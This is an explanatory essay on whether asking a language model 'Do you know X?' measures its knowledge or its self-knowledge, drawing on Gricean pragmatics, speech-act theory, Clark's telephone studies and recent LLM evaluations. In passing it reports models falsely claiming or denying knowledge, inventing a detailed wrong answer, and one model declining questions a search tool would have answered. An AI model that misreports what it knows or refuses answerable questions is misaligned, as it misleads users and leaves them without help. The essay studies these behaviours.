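# Whether yes-no questions about knowledge measure what a language model knows or what it knows about itself

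## What "Do you know X?" can ask

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Its makers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what it writes next. Further training shapes the model to reply helpfully to questions. The weights hold whatever facts the model has. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, note that this knowledge is fixed once training ends and can be incomplete, wrong or out of date.

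It is hard to read facts directly from a model's weights, so evaluators mostly ask the model questions. For example, to test whether a model knows that the actor and singer David Soul comes from Chicago, an evaluator can ask "Which city does David Soul come from?" and check the reply. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) uses this question as its example of plain factual recall. The evaluator can instead ask "Do you know which city David Soul comes from?" and take a yes as a sign that the model has the fact. This takes less work, since a yes or no needs no answer key or marking, but it is less clear whether the yes is useful enough to justify the saving.

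"Which city does David Soul come from?" is a *direct question*, a question about the world. "Do you know which city David Soul comes from?" is a *self-report question*, a yes-no question about whether the model knows the answer to a direct question. (Park and colleagues call it a meta question.)

The self-report question also has two readings. On the *literal reading*, it is about whether the model knows the city. David Soul is only the topic, and whether yes or no is correct depends on a fact about the model. On the *request reading*, it is a polite way of asking to be told the city, just as someone who stops a stranger and asks "Do you know where the station is?" wants directions. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) lists indirect requests for knowledge among the kinds of implied meaning common in conversations with language models. A speaker can cancel the request, for instance by asking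 for only a yes or no, but the words "Do you know" don't cancel it by themselves.

### Four replies

Suppose the model replies "Yes". This fully answers the literal question, but it is unhelpful if the question was a request for the city. The evaluator may want to credit the model with knowing the fact, but the reply doesn't name a city. If asked for one, the model might say Chicago or Liverpool. It might also reply "Yes" to nearly every question of this form.

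"Yes, Chicago" answers both readings of the question, and the evaluator can check whether the city is right. But the evidence that the model has the fact comes from the city, and it would be just as good without the "yes".

Answering only "Chicago" fits the request reading. It shows that the model can produce the fact, but not whether the model could have told in advance that it would get the answer right. An evaluator who counts "Chicago" as a yes would have to count "Liverpool" as one too, since a model that offers either city has behaved as if it knew the answer.

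A model can answer "no" even when it can state the fact, although an evaluator would probably conclude from the "no" that the fact is missing. Park and colleagues asked a model which type of coal is brown and fibrous, and it correctly named lignite. When they put "Do you know the answer?" before the same question, the model claimed not to know. In another of their examples, the model said it did not know when asked directly, but made up a detailed wrong answer when the question followed those same words. That made-up answer was neither a yes nor a no, and it looks more like an attempt to meet a request for the answer.

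### What a question is about and what its answer is evidence of

In each of these cases the evaluator moves from what the question is about to what the reply shows, and that step needs its own justification. Suppose a caller asks a thermometer maker whether the thermometer outside the workshop window reads below zero. The question is about the thermometer, but a yes is also evidence about the weather, and good evidence if the thermometer works. The yes gives the caller very little reason to think that it does work. To find that out, the caller would need another source for the temperature on mild days as well as cold ones, because a thermometer stuck at minus five would correctly indicate below-zero weather all through a hard winter.

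The question "Do you know which city David Soul comes from?" is literally about the model being asked. A yes might be evidence that the model would answer "Chicago" if asked for the city. If the model answers yes more readily about well-documented people, a yes might instead be evidence that David Soul is one of them. It might also reflect a general tendency to answer yes. Rewording the question to emphasize the model doesn't show which explanation is right, because they differ in what caused the yes.

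In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate their own moods, such as happiness, from 0 to 9 during conversations. At the same points, they also asked the models to rate the user's mood, and the ratings changed surprisingly little. The ratings are therefore weak evidence about the model in particular. The study concerns moods, so it does not show that questions about knowledge fail in the same way, but it does show that an evaluator cannot tell what a reply measures from the grammar of the question alone.

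Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) studied a closer case in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, which tested what models do when a web search is available. They gave five commercial models 200 general-knowledge questions and 200 questions about news that, as far as they could tell, was too recent to be in the training data. Two of the models, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast, searched on at least 90% of the news questions and about 1% of the general ones. Some of this apparent self-assessment was a response to wording. A time cue, such as a year or the word "recent", appeared in 58% of the news questions but in only one of the general ones. Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored how far each model acted on gaps in its knowledge, on a scale from −1 to 1. These two models scored about 0.84 on news questions with a cue and just under 0.6 on those without. Pathirage and Srijomkwan describe their scores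 as measuring what triggers a search. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) also limits its claims. It scores how often models hold back, how often they flatly assert something false and how well their confidence tracks their accuracy, and it makes no claim about an inner capacity for self-knowledge.

### Four cases

*Self-knowledge* here means a model's ability to tell which direct questions it can answer correctly. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines it similarly, as the capacity to recognise what one knows and does not know. The survey distinguishes it from self-expression, the ability to put one's knowledge faithfully into words. Neither term implies that the model is conscious.

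Testing for self-knowledge requires a separate check on the model's yes or no, like the caller's other source for the temperature. The direct question provides that check. Park and colleagues asked each model both questions in separate conversations, so that the model could not base its yes or no on an answer it had just written. Each item then falls into one of four cases. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the rates they report for GPT 5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, and Llama3.2 3B, a much smaller model from Meta.

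| Direct question | Self-report question | What the pair shows | GPT 5.2 | Llama3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can answer | Yes | Match: has the fact and reports having it | 81% | 9% |
| Can answer | No | Mismatch: has the fact and reports lacking it | 4% | 45% |
| Cannot answer | Yes | Mismatch: lacks the fact and reports having it | 11% | 6% |
| Cannot answer | No | Match: lacks the fact and reports lacking it | 3% | 41% |

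(Rounding keeps the columns from adding up to exactly 100.)

In the two matched cases, counting yeses gives the item the same score as marking answers, so the item cannot show whether the evaluator has measured knowledge or self-knowledge. Only the mismatched cases distinguish the two. If the model replies "Chicago" to the direct question and "No" to the self-report question, it has the knowledge but fails to recognise that it does. If it replies "Liverpool" and "Yes", the yes is both a false sign of knowledge and a mistake about what the model knows.

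A high share of matches does not show that a model can tell the questions it can answer from those it can't. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores this ability by adding the two matched cases together. But GPT 5.2 answered about 85% of the direct questions correctly, so a program that gave the same answers and always said "Yes" when asked whether it knew them would have matched on about 85% of items, slightly more than GPT 5.2 did. The matches are still needed to work out how often each kind of error occurs.

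For Llama3.2 3B, the mismatches make up half of all items. An evaluator who trusted its yeses would credit it with about 15 facts in every 100, about 6 of them wrongly, and would miss 45 that it could produce on request. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of models that take in images as well as text, uses the same kind of grid. It treats a refusal to answer as the "No", and counts refusing a question whose answer the model knows as one of the errors.

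Mismatches on this scale would be less surprising if separate parts of the model did the two jobs, even though one set of weights produces both replies. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a case study in which the mechanism for recognising a familiar person or thing appeared to work separately from the mechanisms for retrieving facts about it. A model built like that could recognise David Soul's name but be unable to name a city.

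In the table, "cannot answer" means that the model failed a particular test, and a different test can move an item to another row. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the model Qwen2.5-72B a definition of "unilateralism" and asked for the word. It answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. Yet it picked "unilateralism" from four options in whatever order they were listed, and when told that the word began with u, it produced the word in all 20 attempts. After the researchers rejected its wrong answer and gave it the option of saying that the word was on the tip of its tongue, it replied that it did not know the word. That "No" is a match under the naming test but a mismatch under the recognition test. Xia and colleagues call the episode unusually clean, and they point out that a model can sometimes pass a four-option test by working out which word fits. Still,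 among the English words that models persistently failed to name, they could recognise about 11 for every one they could not.

### Where the difference matters

The distinction matters when a system acts on the yes or no, for example by looking things up only when the model says it does not know. A false yes then leads to an answer from faulty memory, and a false no causes an unnecessary search. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Knowledge Guided Retrieval Augmentation for Large Language Models*, tried an early version. They asked the model "Do you need additional information to answer this question?" and fetched passages from Wikipedia if it replied yes. With InstructGPT, this gave an average score of 65.8 over five sets of questions, compared with 66.4 for always looking things up and 65.5 for never doing so. Using the model's track record worked better than asking it. A rule that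 found similar past questions and checked whether looking things up had helped the model with those reached 68.2. Those are old models, but Tang and colleagues, reviewing the field in November 2026, still describe models as poor judges of where their knowledge ends.

The question can also be used to decide whether a model should abstain, but an accurate "no" can still lead to the wrong action. In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's test, Mistral Small did not use its search tool on 152 of 191 news questions, and it declined to answer 90 of those. When it did search, it got 38 of 39 right. Declining is reasonable when a model lacks the knowledge and has no other way to get the answer, but here a search would probably have supplied it.

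Another evaluator may want to know how much a model knows. Park and colleagues tested three commercial models from late 2025 on the same trivia. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 93.2% of the direct questions correctly, Gemini 3 Flash 92.7% and GPT 5.2 85.2%. On the self-report questions, Gemini answered yes 96.3% of the time, GPT 5.2 92.6% and Claude 82.2%. Ranking the models by how often they answered yes would put Claude last, even though it answered the most direct questions correctly.

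## The literal question, the implied request and how the request is cancelled

Comparing yes-rates in this way assumes that all three models interpreted the question the same way. A model that treats "Do you know X?" as a request for X answers yes or no for different reasons from one that treats it as a question about its knowledge. Since the 1970s, philosophers and linguists have studied how people use such questions both literally and as requests. Their stock example is "Can you pass the salt?", but the explanation applies to "Do you know the time?" with little change.

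### From the question to the request

The philosopher H. P. Grice, in *Logic and Conversation* (1975), separated what a speaker says, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker conveys by saying it. He called the conveyed part an *implicature*. In one of his examples, a driver beside a stalled car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by has not said the garage is open, but the reply would be no help if it were shut, so the driver can assume the passer-by thinks the garage is, or at least may be, open.

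Grice's explanation rests on his cooperative principle, which holds that people in a conversation expect each other to contribute what its purpose requires at that point. Under his more specific maxims, speakers should give as much information as the purpose needs and no more, say only what they believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. When the literal meaning of a remark seems to fall short, the hearer looks for something further that the speaker could mean. This further meaning counts as a conversational implicature only if the hearer could work it out from the words, the maxims and shared background.

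Grice stated his maxims for exchanges of information, and said they needed to be broadened to cover attempts to direct what other people do. The philosopher John Searle provided an account of requests in *Indirect speech acts* (1979), which deals with speakers who mean what they say and also mean something more. A speaker who says "I want you to do it" is stating a wish, but is mainly making a request.

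Searle held that a request must meet certain conditions, which course notes from the University of Mosul (2025) set out. The hearer must be able to do the act, the speaker must want the hearer to do it, the speaker must be referring to a future act by the hearer, and the utterance must count as an attempt to get the hearer to do it. A speaker can hint at a request by mentioning one of these conditions. "I want you to do it" mentions the speaker's wish, and "Can you pass the salt?" asks about the hearer's ability. In "Do you know the time?", the requested act is telling the speaker the time, which the hearer can do only if he or she knows it.

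Suppose a stranger in the street asks "Do you know the time?" The hearer could reason like this:

1. The stranger has asked whether the hearer knows the time.
2. The stranger is presumably cooperative, so the question has some point.
3. A bare "yes" would be useless to a stranger, who has no interest in the hearer's knowledge for its own sake.
4. The hearer can tell the stranger the time only by knowing it, so the question is about a condition for doing so.
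5. People in the street often want to know the time, and they usually get it by asking someone.
6. The stranger can expect the hearer to see all this, and has done nothing to head it off.
7. So the stranger is asking the hearer to say what time it is.

Grice's principle explains why the hearer looks for a further point, and Searle's conditions explain why the hearer settles on this request rather than, say, an offer to sell a watch. Grice claimed only that a hearer could work out the request this way. Blome-Tillmann, in *Conversational Implicatures (and How to Spot Them)*, points out that the actual mental process may be quite different. Herbert Clark's telephone experiments were an early attempt to find out how people respond.

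Allen and Perrault's *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts* describes a computer program that did go through such steps. The program, which built on Cohen and Perrault's *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts* (1979), played the clerk at a station's information booth. A traveller asks "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?" Taken literally, the question means that the traveller wants to know whether the clerk knows the departure time. The clerk infers that the traveller wants the clerk to know the time, then that the traveller wants to be told it, and finally that the traveller wants to know it. The clerk replies "Yes, at 3:15."

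Even if the traveller wanted only a yes or no, the clerk could give the same reply, adding the time to be helpful. For Allen and Perrault, the two cases differ in whether the clerk believes that the traveller meant the clerk to make these inferences. The difference matters when the clerk can't give the time, because a plain "no" is enough for a yes-no question, but a request calls for a reason. Since the same reply fits both cases, a model's "Yes, Chicago" doesn't show that the model took the question as a request.

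### Cancelling the request

Grice described two ways a speaker can cancel an implicature. In *explicit cancellation*, the speaker adds words that take it back. The passer-by could say that there is a garage round the corner but it is closed at this time of day. Blome-Tillmann contrasts this with "John is a bachelor, but he is married", where the addition contradicts the first clause.

"Do you know it? Don't tell me" explicitly cancels the implied request for the answer. Someone guessing the time from the position of the sun might say this if they only want to be sure that the other person can check the guess. The question and the instruction are consistent, whereas "Tell me the time. Don't tell me" makes sense only if the speaker has changed their mind.

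In *contextual cancellation*, the situation removes the implicature without any change in wording. In Allen and Perrault's example, a parent leaving a child at a railway station asks, "Do you know when the train leaves?" The parent most likely knows the time already and expects a yes or no as confirmation, so a child who says "Yes" and waves goodbye has answered properly.

Recorded dialogue contains such switches, but they are hard to find. In *Reasoning Requirements for Indirect Speech Act Interpretation*, Sarathy, Tsuetaki and colleagues searched more than 15,000 utterances by people working on practical tasks with a partner or a robot. They found 20 pairs with the same or nearly the same wording in which one utterance was an indirect request for action and the other was a plain question. They also give the example of a caregiver who asks a disabled person "can you open the door?" to find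 out whether the person can.

### An argument from cancellation

Cancellation suggests an argument that yes-no questions about knowledge really do get a model to describe itself:

1. The grammatical answers to "Do you know X?" are "I know" and "I do not know".
2. The request to be told X is no part of that content, because a speaker can cancel it without contradiction.
3. An evaluator who accepts only yes or no has cancelled the request.
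4. So the reply is a report on the model's own state.

The claim about grammar is the most secure. "Yes", in reply to "Do you know which city David Soul comes from?", is short for "Yes, I know which city he comes from", even when the person asking obviously wants more than a yes. The sociologist Emanuel Schegloff remarks in *Presequences and Indirection* (1988) that a mere "yes" to "Do you have a match?" is liable to sound like a joke or a tease. The tease works because "yes" answers the literal question. Questions that assume something false, such as "Do you know when David Soul won the Nobel Prize?", raise a separate difficulty.

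### Is the request part of the meaning?

Blome-Tillmann explains that Grice treated cancellability as a necessary condition for conversational implicature. A suggestion that a speaker can't cancel is therefore not a conversational implicature, but being cancellable doesn't prove that a suggestion is one. Allott (2018), in *Conversational implicature*, likewise warns that none of the usual tests is fail-safe. It is still standard to infer that a suggestion is not part of the meaning because a speaker can cancel it, and teaching notes from the University of Washington state this as a general rule.

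Ambiguous words show why. A speaker can say "Meet me by the bank, and I don't mean the one with the cash machines" without contradiction, even though a place that keeps money is one of the ordinary meanings of "bank". The speaker is choosing between two meanings, not withdrawing an implicature.

In *Explicit Indirection*, Lepore and Stone argue that "Can you pass the salt?" is ambiguous too. They think English grammar gives it both a plain question meaning and a request-like meaning, and that hearers don't derive one from the other. Their evidence is that the request-like meaning depends on the exact wording. "Are you capable of passing the salt?" asks about the same ability but does not regularly serve as a request, and Hinkelman and Allen observe the same of "Are you able to pass the salt?" The word "please" sounds natural with "I'd like a drink" but odd after "I'm thirsty", although either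 remark might get the speaker a drink. The formulas also differ between languages. Hungarian speakers, for example, can apologise with words that literally mean "Don't be angry".

"Do you know the time?" behaves the same way. "Do you know the time, please?" is normal English, but "Does your knowledge include the time, please?" is not. This is awkward for Grice, who expected a different wording with the same content to carry the same implicature. He allowed exceptions where the manner of speaking matters, and a speaker who chooses a stilted phrase may be hinting that they are not making the usual request.

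Lepore and Stone also spell out what the request-like meaning would be. It raises the question whether the hearer can do something, and it expresses a preference that the hearer do it if the answer is yes. They write this as

?◊p ; if (⊳◊p) (!p)

p means the hearer does the act, and ◊p means p is possible. The symbol ? marks a question, ⊳ marks added information and ! marks a preference. The plain question is ?◊p on its own.

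They work this out only for "can", but the structure also fits "Do you know the time?" There are three possible situations: the hearer knows the time and tells it, knows it and keeps quiet, or doesn't know it. The question distinguishes the first two from the third, and the conditional preference ranks the first above the second. A "yes" rules out only the third situation, so the preference still applies, and a hearer who says "Yes" and walks off has gone against what the speaker expressed. If the hearer says "No", both ranked situations are ruled out and the request is cancelled.

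Lepore and Stone think indirect requests are polite partly because they let someone who would rather not help claim to be unable to, and English speakers treat such excuses as a formality. A "no" to "Do you know X?" could therefore be a way of declining to answer, and in that case an evaluator who scored it as ignorance would be mistaken.

Morgan (1978), in *Two types of convention in indirect speech acts*, took a position between Grice's and theirs. He distinguished conventions of language, which give sentences their literal meanings, from conventions of usage, which govern what people use those sentences to do. "Can you pass the salt?" keeps its literal meaning, but a convention of usage attaches the request to it, so hearers no longer need to work the request out. Morgan called this a short-circuited implicature. Simons and Zollman (2019), in *Natural Conventions and Indirect Speech Acts*,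 also treat English indirect requests as conventional, using the philosopher David Lewis's account of convention.

If Lepore and Stone are right, cancellation does not show that the request lies outside the meaning, so the argument loses its stated reason for that claim. But the argument does not need the claim. Morgan's account leaves the literal question intact. On Lepore and Stone's account, both meanings raise the question of whether the hearer knows, and "yes" and "no" answer that question whichever meaning is intended.

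The problem would be worse if the question were a complete idiom. People no longer use "How do you do?" to ask anything, so the reply doesn't report how the person is doing. Grice accepted that an implicature might become part of a phrase's meaning, though he thought any such claim needed special justification. "Do you know the time?" has not become a complete idiom, since "No, sorry" is still a straight answer to it.

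### What a yes-or-no rule cancels

An evaluator can "accept only yes or no" either by telling the model in the prompt to reply with a single word, or by leaving the prompt alone and counting only the yeses and noes afterwards. The second method cannot cancel the implied request, because the scoring rule is not in the prompt. According to Grice, a hearer works out what a speaker implies from facts that both have and that both know or assume they share.

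An instruction in the prompt is at least available to the model. But it restricts the reply, and the asker may still want more. A woman on the telephone might whisper to her husband, "Just nod. Do you know where the car keys are?" She wants the keys, so she will expect him to point after he nods. A model could similarly treat a one-word "yes" as a promise to give the answer next.

A defender of the argument can reply that the husband's promise is evidence of knowledge, because he can't keep it unless he knows where the keys are. This is a good reply for car keys, and also for salt, since a guest who can't reach it can't pass it. The reply is weaker for facts, because a model that doesn't know where David Soul comes from can still name a city. Park and colleagues' model did something similar when it made up a detailed answer after the words "Do you know the answer?" A "yes" from a model like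 that might express only a readiness to produce an answer, and its yes-rate would measure that readiness.

The defender is right that "yes" means "I know", so a model that says it only because it is ready to answer has said something false whenever it lacks the fact. This supports a claim about what the reply means, but it doesn't tell an evaluator why the model said yes. Adding "Don't tell me" to the question removes the implied promise to supply the fact more directly than a format rule does, because the model is no longer being asked for the fact.

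### A third reading

The argument also assumes that cancelling the request leaves only the literal question. Schegloff found another possibility in recordings of ordinary talk. He studied misunderstandings in which someone responds to a remark, realises from the other person's reply that they misunderstood it, and responds again. These episodes are useful because the same listener interprets the same words twice in the same setting.

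In one recording, a family is about to sit down to dinner. The mother says she and the father have to go in different directions, and she wants to talk about where she is going that night. Her son Russ says he knows where she is going, and he is right. She then asks, "Do you know who's going to that meeting?" Russ replies, "Who." His mother says she doesn't know. Russ says "Oh" and tells her that two women, whom he names, will probably be there, along with some of the teachers and the counsellors.

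So Russ had a good idea of the answer when he said "Who." He didn't give it because he took his mother's question as the start of an announcement, like "Guess what", which Schegloff calls a *pre-announcement*. A listener who wants to hear the news normally replies with the question word or "no". Russ treated the question as a request only after he learned that his mother had no news to give.

The other recording is of a telephone call between two friends. The caller, jokingly using titles and surnames, asks whether the friend knows where "Mr. Williams" is. After some confusion, the caller explains that he means Leo. The friend says "No," and the caller answers only "Oh. Okay." The friend then asks whether Leo is down in Mexico or somewhere, and the caller doesn't know. The friend now realises that the caller is looking for Leo, and the caller begins to explain that Leo's brother had called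 him.

Schegloff argues, based on what came next, that the friend meant that "No" as an invitation to go on, though it looks like a plain admission of ignorance. The friend was expecting news of Leo and, when none came, tried to guess it.

Both speakers wanted the information, as the standard account predicts, but neither listener at first took the question as a request for it or as a plain question about what he knew. Schegloff criticizes speech act theory for taking the single utterance as its unit, when people interpret an utterance by what came before it and what it seems to lead to. Russ's mother, for example, had just said that she had something to talk about. These two cases show that the listeners' reading exists, but they come from a small collection of misunderstandings and can't show how common it is.

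A yes-or-no rule does not exclude it. The rule would stop Russ from replying "Who" but allow "No", which invites an announcement just as well. A model trained on large amounts of human conversation might say "no" to "Do you know what happened in Paris yesterday?" for the same reason as Leo's friend. This seems less likely for a trivia question with no conversation around it, because nothing suggests the asker has news.

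### When the asker already knows

Teachers and examiners often ask "Do you know X?" when they know X themselves, so they can't be asking in order to find out X. Under a rule in Allen and Perrault's model, an interpretation became less plausible if it had the speaker trying to bring about something the speaker believed was already the case.

A question of this form can still call for more than yes or no when the asker doesn't need the information. A teacher who asks "Do you know what seven eights are?" expects to hear "fifty-six", and a pupil who says only "Yes" will probably hear "Well?" The teacher wants the answer as proof that the pupil knows it, whereas the parent at the station takes the child's word.

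An evaluator with an answer key already knows the fact, as the teacher does, and wants to find out whether the model knows it too. An evaluator who counts yeses is like the parent and accepts the model's claim to know the fact without checking it. Park and colleagues used both approaches, since their direct question required the model to prove it knew the fact and their self-report question only required it to say so.

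A pupil knows from being in a classroom that the teacher already knows the answer, but a model has only the prompt to go on. An evaluator with an answer key and someone settling an argument could both ask "Do you know which city David Soul comes from?" in exactly those words. Unless the prompt makes the difference plain, the evaluator's knowledge is not shared background, so it can't cancel the request as the parent's situation does. A model might still guess from the style of the question that it is part of a test, but that guess would not show which reading is right, because examiners usually want the answer.

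### From a report to evidence

If the prompt cancels the request and nothing in it suggests an announcement or an exam, the model's "yes" means "I know the city." If a report on something is just a statement about it, this reply is a report on the model's own state. But people usually expect a report to depend on the facts it describes, and an argument about the meaning of words cannot establish that the model's "yes" depends on whether it knows the city.

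An accurate report about oneself may be evidence mainly about something else, as when a yes about David Soul mostly shows that he is well known. That does not make the argument's conclusion false, as long as the conclusion concerns what the reply is about rather than what it is evidence of. Polling firms measure a politician's fame by the share of people who say they know who the politician is. That share could not measure fame if people were not answering about themselves.

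## How people and models choose between the readings

A stranger who is asked "Do you know the time?" might answer "Yes, I do", "Yes, it's six" or just "Six". These replies respond to different readings of the question, so counting how often people give each one can show how they interpret it. Clark (1979), in *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts*, built a small mathematical model from this idea and tested it by telephoning 950 shops, banks and restaurants in and around San Francisco.

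### Clark's model

People who phrase a request as a question don't always care about the literal answer. Suppose someone has been reading square roots aloud from a table, and a colleague says, "Now can you tell me the square root of 10?" The colleague wants the number and knows that the reader can give it, so the question form is only polite and "3.16" is a complete reply. If the colleague says the same thing to someone in an armchair with a newspaper, the colleague still wants the number but doesn't know whether that person can supply it, so "Yes, it's 3.16" is more natural.

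The hearer can't be certain what the asker means, so Clark's model gives the hearer two estimates. The chance that the asker means the literal question seriously is q, and the chance that the asker means the request is r. A cooperative hearer then follows two rules:

1. Answer the literal question with probability q.
2. After answering it, go on to meet the request with probability r. After skipping it, always meet the request, because the asker expects some reply.

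These rules produce three kinds of reply, whose probabilities add up to 1:

| Kind of reply | Example | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | "Yes, I do" | q(1 − r) |
| Answer plus information | "Yes, it's six" | qr |
| Information alone | "Six" | 1 − q |

A researcher can also work backwards from the replies. If a, b and c are the shares of people who give an answer alone, an answer plus information, and information alone, then

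q = a + b

r = b / (a + b)

For example, Clark's caller asked 30 shops "Do you close before seven tonight?" Four said only yes or no, 17 answered the question and also gave their closing time, 8 gave only the closing time, and one reply fitted none of these. Leaving out that reply, 21 of 29 shops answered the question, so q is 21/29, or 0.72. Of those 21, 17 also gave the time, so r is 17/21, or 0.81.

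The model has two unknowns, and the three shares contain only two independent numbers, so it fits any set of replies perfectly and a good fit is no evidence for it. Testing it requires checking whether q and r move in the predicted direction when the wording or the situation changes. Clark also considered two other schemes, in which the hearer either decides about the request first or makes both decisions at once. They give different numbers but similar patterns. He preferred the scheme above partly because the order of its decisions matches the order in which people speak.

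In this scheme, r depends only on the people who answered the literal question, so it is unreliable when there are few of them. One of Clark's values for r, 0.75, comes from four shopkeepers, one of whom said only "yes".

### The telephone experiments

The caller was a friendly-sounding 23-year-old woman. She rang businesses from the Yellow Pages once each, said "Hi", asked one question and wrote down the reply word for word. Across five experiments she asked small shops when they closed, liquor shops about prices, banks about interest rates and restaurants about credit cards. The table shows most of the results.

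| Business | Question | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shops | "Could you tell me what time you close tonight?" | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | "Would you mind telling me what time you close tonight?" | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| | "Do you close before seven tonight?" | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Liquor shops | "Could you tell me the price for a fifth of Jim Beam?" | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| | "Do you have a price for a fifth of Jim Beam?" | 0.44 | 0.95 |
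| | "Does a fifth of Jim Beam cost more than $5?" | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Banks | "Can you please tell me what the interest is on your regular savings account?" | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| | "Can you tell me…?" | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| | "Are you able to tell me…?" | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Restaurants | "Do you accept Master Charge cards?" | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| | "Do you accept credit cards?" | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| | "Do you accept any kinds of credit cards?" | 0.67 | 0.85 |
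| | "Do you accept any other credit cards?" | 0.10 | 0.80 |

(A fifth is a bottle size. The liquor figures also include calls about a second brand or a slightly higher price. The restaurant figures cover only restaurants for which the true answer was yes. No shop answered the first question literally, so its r comes from one of Clark's other schemes.)

The caller also asked 30 shops directly, "What time do you close tonight?" None of the shopkeepers began with "yes", which shows that those who said "yes" to other wordings weren't doing so merely to fill time or to show that they had heard.

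"Do you close before seven tonight?" differs from the "Could you tell me…?" version in several ways. "Could you tell me" is a conventional way to ask for something. It also makes explicit what the caller wants the shopkeeper to do, which Clark calls transparency. And a shopkeeper can almost always say when the shop closes. Any of these could explain why q rises from 0 to 0.72.

The bank calls isolate the effect of conventional wording. "Can you tell me" and "Are you able to tell me" ask about the same ability and make the same request, but more than twice as many clerks answered the less common form literally. Adding "please" to "Can you" halved q from 0.16 to 0.08, although so few clerks answered literally that the drop could be due to chance.

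Transparency seems to matter too. "Do you have a price for…?" is a conventional request, like "Do you have a match?", but it leaves out what the shopkeeper should do with the price. Its q was 0.44, compared with 0.16 for "Could you tell me the price?"

The evidence on obviousness is weaker. Clark expected hearers to take the literal question more seriously when they might not know the answer. Staff at liquor shops answered the literal question in "Could you tell me" 8% of the time when the caller wanted the closing time and 16% when she wanted a price, which they were less likely to have ready. Chance could explain a gap that small. Also, 10 of the 15 who said "yes" about the price then left the telephone to check it, so they may have meant "hold on".

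### Guessing why the caller asks

The other cue was the caller's apparent purpose. Before asking whether a bottle of Jim Beam cost more than $5, the caller told some liquor shops "I want to buy some bourbon" and others "I've got $5 to spend". A caller with only $5 has an obvious use for a yes or no, and q was 0.67 for those calls, compared with 0.50 for the others. The difference in r was too small to mean much.

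Purpose had much larger effects in the restaurant calls, where the sentence stayed nearly the same. Clark suggests that restaurant owners worked out which cards the caller probably had. Someone who asks about Master Charge most likely wants to pay with it, so "yes" is enough. All 32 owners who accepted it said yes, and only two also mentioned other cards. Someone who asks about "any kinds of credit cards" probably has several but not all, and needs to hear which ones the restaurant takes. Owners heard "Do you accept any other credit cards?" after already saying yes to one card. Another "yes" alone would have told the caller very little, and most owners just listed the cards.

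Owners volunteered more information when the true answer was no. About 30% of those who did not accept Master Charge or American Express also mentioned other cards, compared with 3% of those who accepted the card in question. Of those who took no credit cards, 38% answered the general questions by mentioning personal cheques. The owners seem to have responded to the caller's problem, how to pay for dinner, and not just to the question.

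The owners also considered what a bare "yes" would suggest. When the caller asked about credit cards in general, every owner who accepted just one card named it, but only 60% of those who accepted all five said so. If a restaurant takes only Visa, "Yes, we accept credit cards" is true but could lead a customer to bring a card the restaurant doesn't take.

Two other patterns in the replies support Clark's account without relying on his formulas. People answered more casually and more briefly when the question was plainly a request. Liquor shopkeepers used the formal "yes", rather than "yeah" or "sure", in 70% of their affirmative answers to "Does a fifth of Jim Beam cost more than $5?" but in 20–25% of those to the conventional requests. Bank clerks gave the interest rate as a fragment rather than a full sentence 64% of the time after "Can you tell me" but 38% of the time after "Are you able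 to tell me".

### What the "yes" was answering

Seven shopkeepers who were asked "Would you mind telling me what time you close tonight?" answered the literal question before giving the time. Only one said "no". The other six said "yes" or something like it, even though that literally means they did mind.

Clark's preferred explanation is that people who said "yes" to "Would you mind" were answering a different question, "Will you tell me?", which the caller had only implied. If so, a "yes" before the information can be an answer to the implied question. The mistake is visible with "Would you mind" because the two questions need opposite answers. In reply to "Do you know the time?", "yes" can mean either "I know it" or "I'll tell you", so "Yes, it's six" doesn't show which question the speaker was answering.

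A "yes" may also just be polite. In Clark and Schunk (1980), in *Polite responses to polite requests*, people judged "Yes, I can — it's up the street" more polite than "It's up the street" as a reply to "Can you tell me where Jordan Hall is?" Clark's model can include this. If p is how far the hearer wants to go in being polite, the chance of answering the literal question rises from q to

q + p(1 − q)

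So a hearer who is sure that the question is only a courtesy (q = 0) but wants to be fairly polite (p = 0.5) still says "yes" half the time. This may be why students on a California campus said "yes" first in 57% of cases when another student asked, "Could you tell me the time?" When the caller asked shops for their closing times in almost the same words, the answer began with "yes" at none of the small shops and only 8% of the liquor shops. Clark attributes the difference to the students meeting face to face, which might have made them feel more obliged to be polite.

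People who reply only "It's up the street" may still have noticed the literal question. Clark and Schunk asked 30 students to rate 54 requests for everyday information, in 18 wordings, from 1 (very polite) to 7 (very impolite). Requests for permission, such as "May I ask you…?", averaged 2.16, while "Shouldn't you tell me…?" averaged 5.77. The speaker is asking to be told something in every case, so Clark and Schunk argue that the difference comes from the literal question and that people must take it in. People might instead have simply learned how polite each phrase is. Clark and Schunk accept this possibility but ask why the learned levels would match the literal meanings so well.

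### Where "Do you know" fits

The first example in Clark's paper is "Do you know the time?", but the caller never asked a question of that form. The closest one she asked is probably "Do you have a price for a fifth of Jim Beam?" Both are familiar ways to ask for information, and both name the information without using a verb like "tell". If hearers treated "Do you know X?" the same way, a little under half would answer the literal question and nearly all would give the information, but this is a guess based on one similar wording.

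If obviousness matters as Clark expected, the result would also depend on X, because people would take the literal question more seriously on harder items. "Do you know what the capital of France is?" sounds odd as a serious question about an adult's knowledge, while "Do you know who won the 1931 Tour de France?" does not. An evaluator who puts "Do you know" in front of a hundred trivia questions could then be asking for something slightly different each time.

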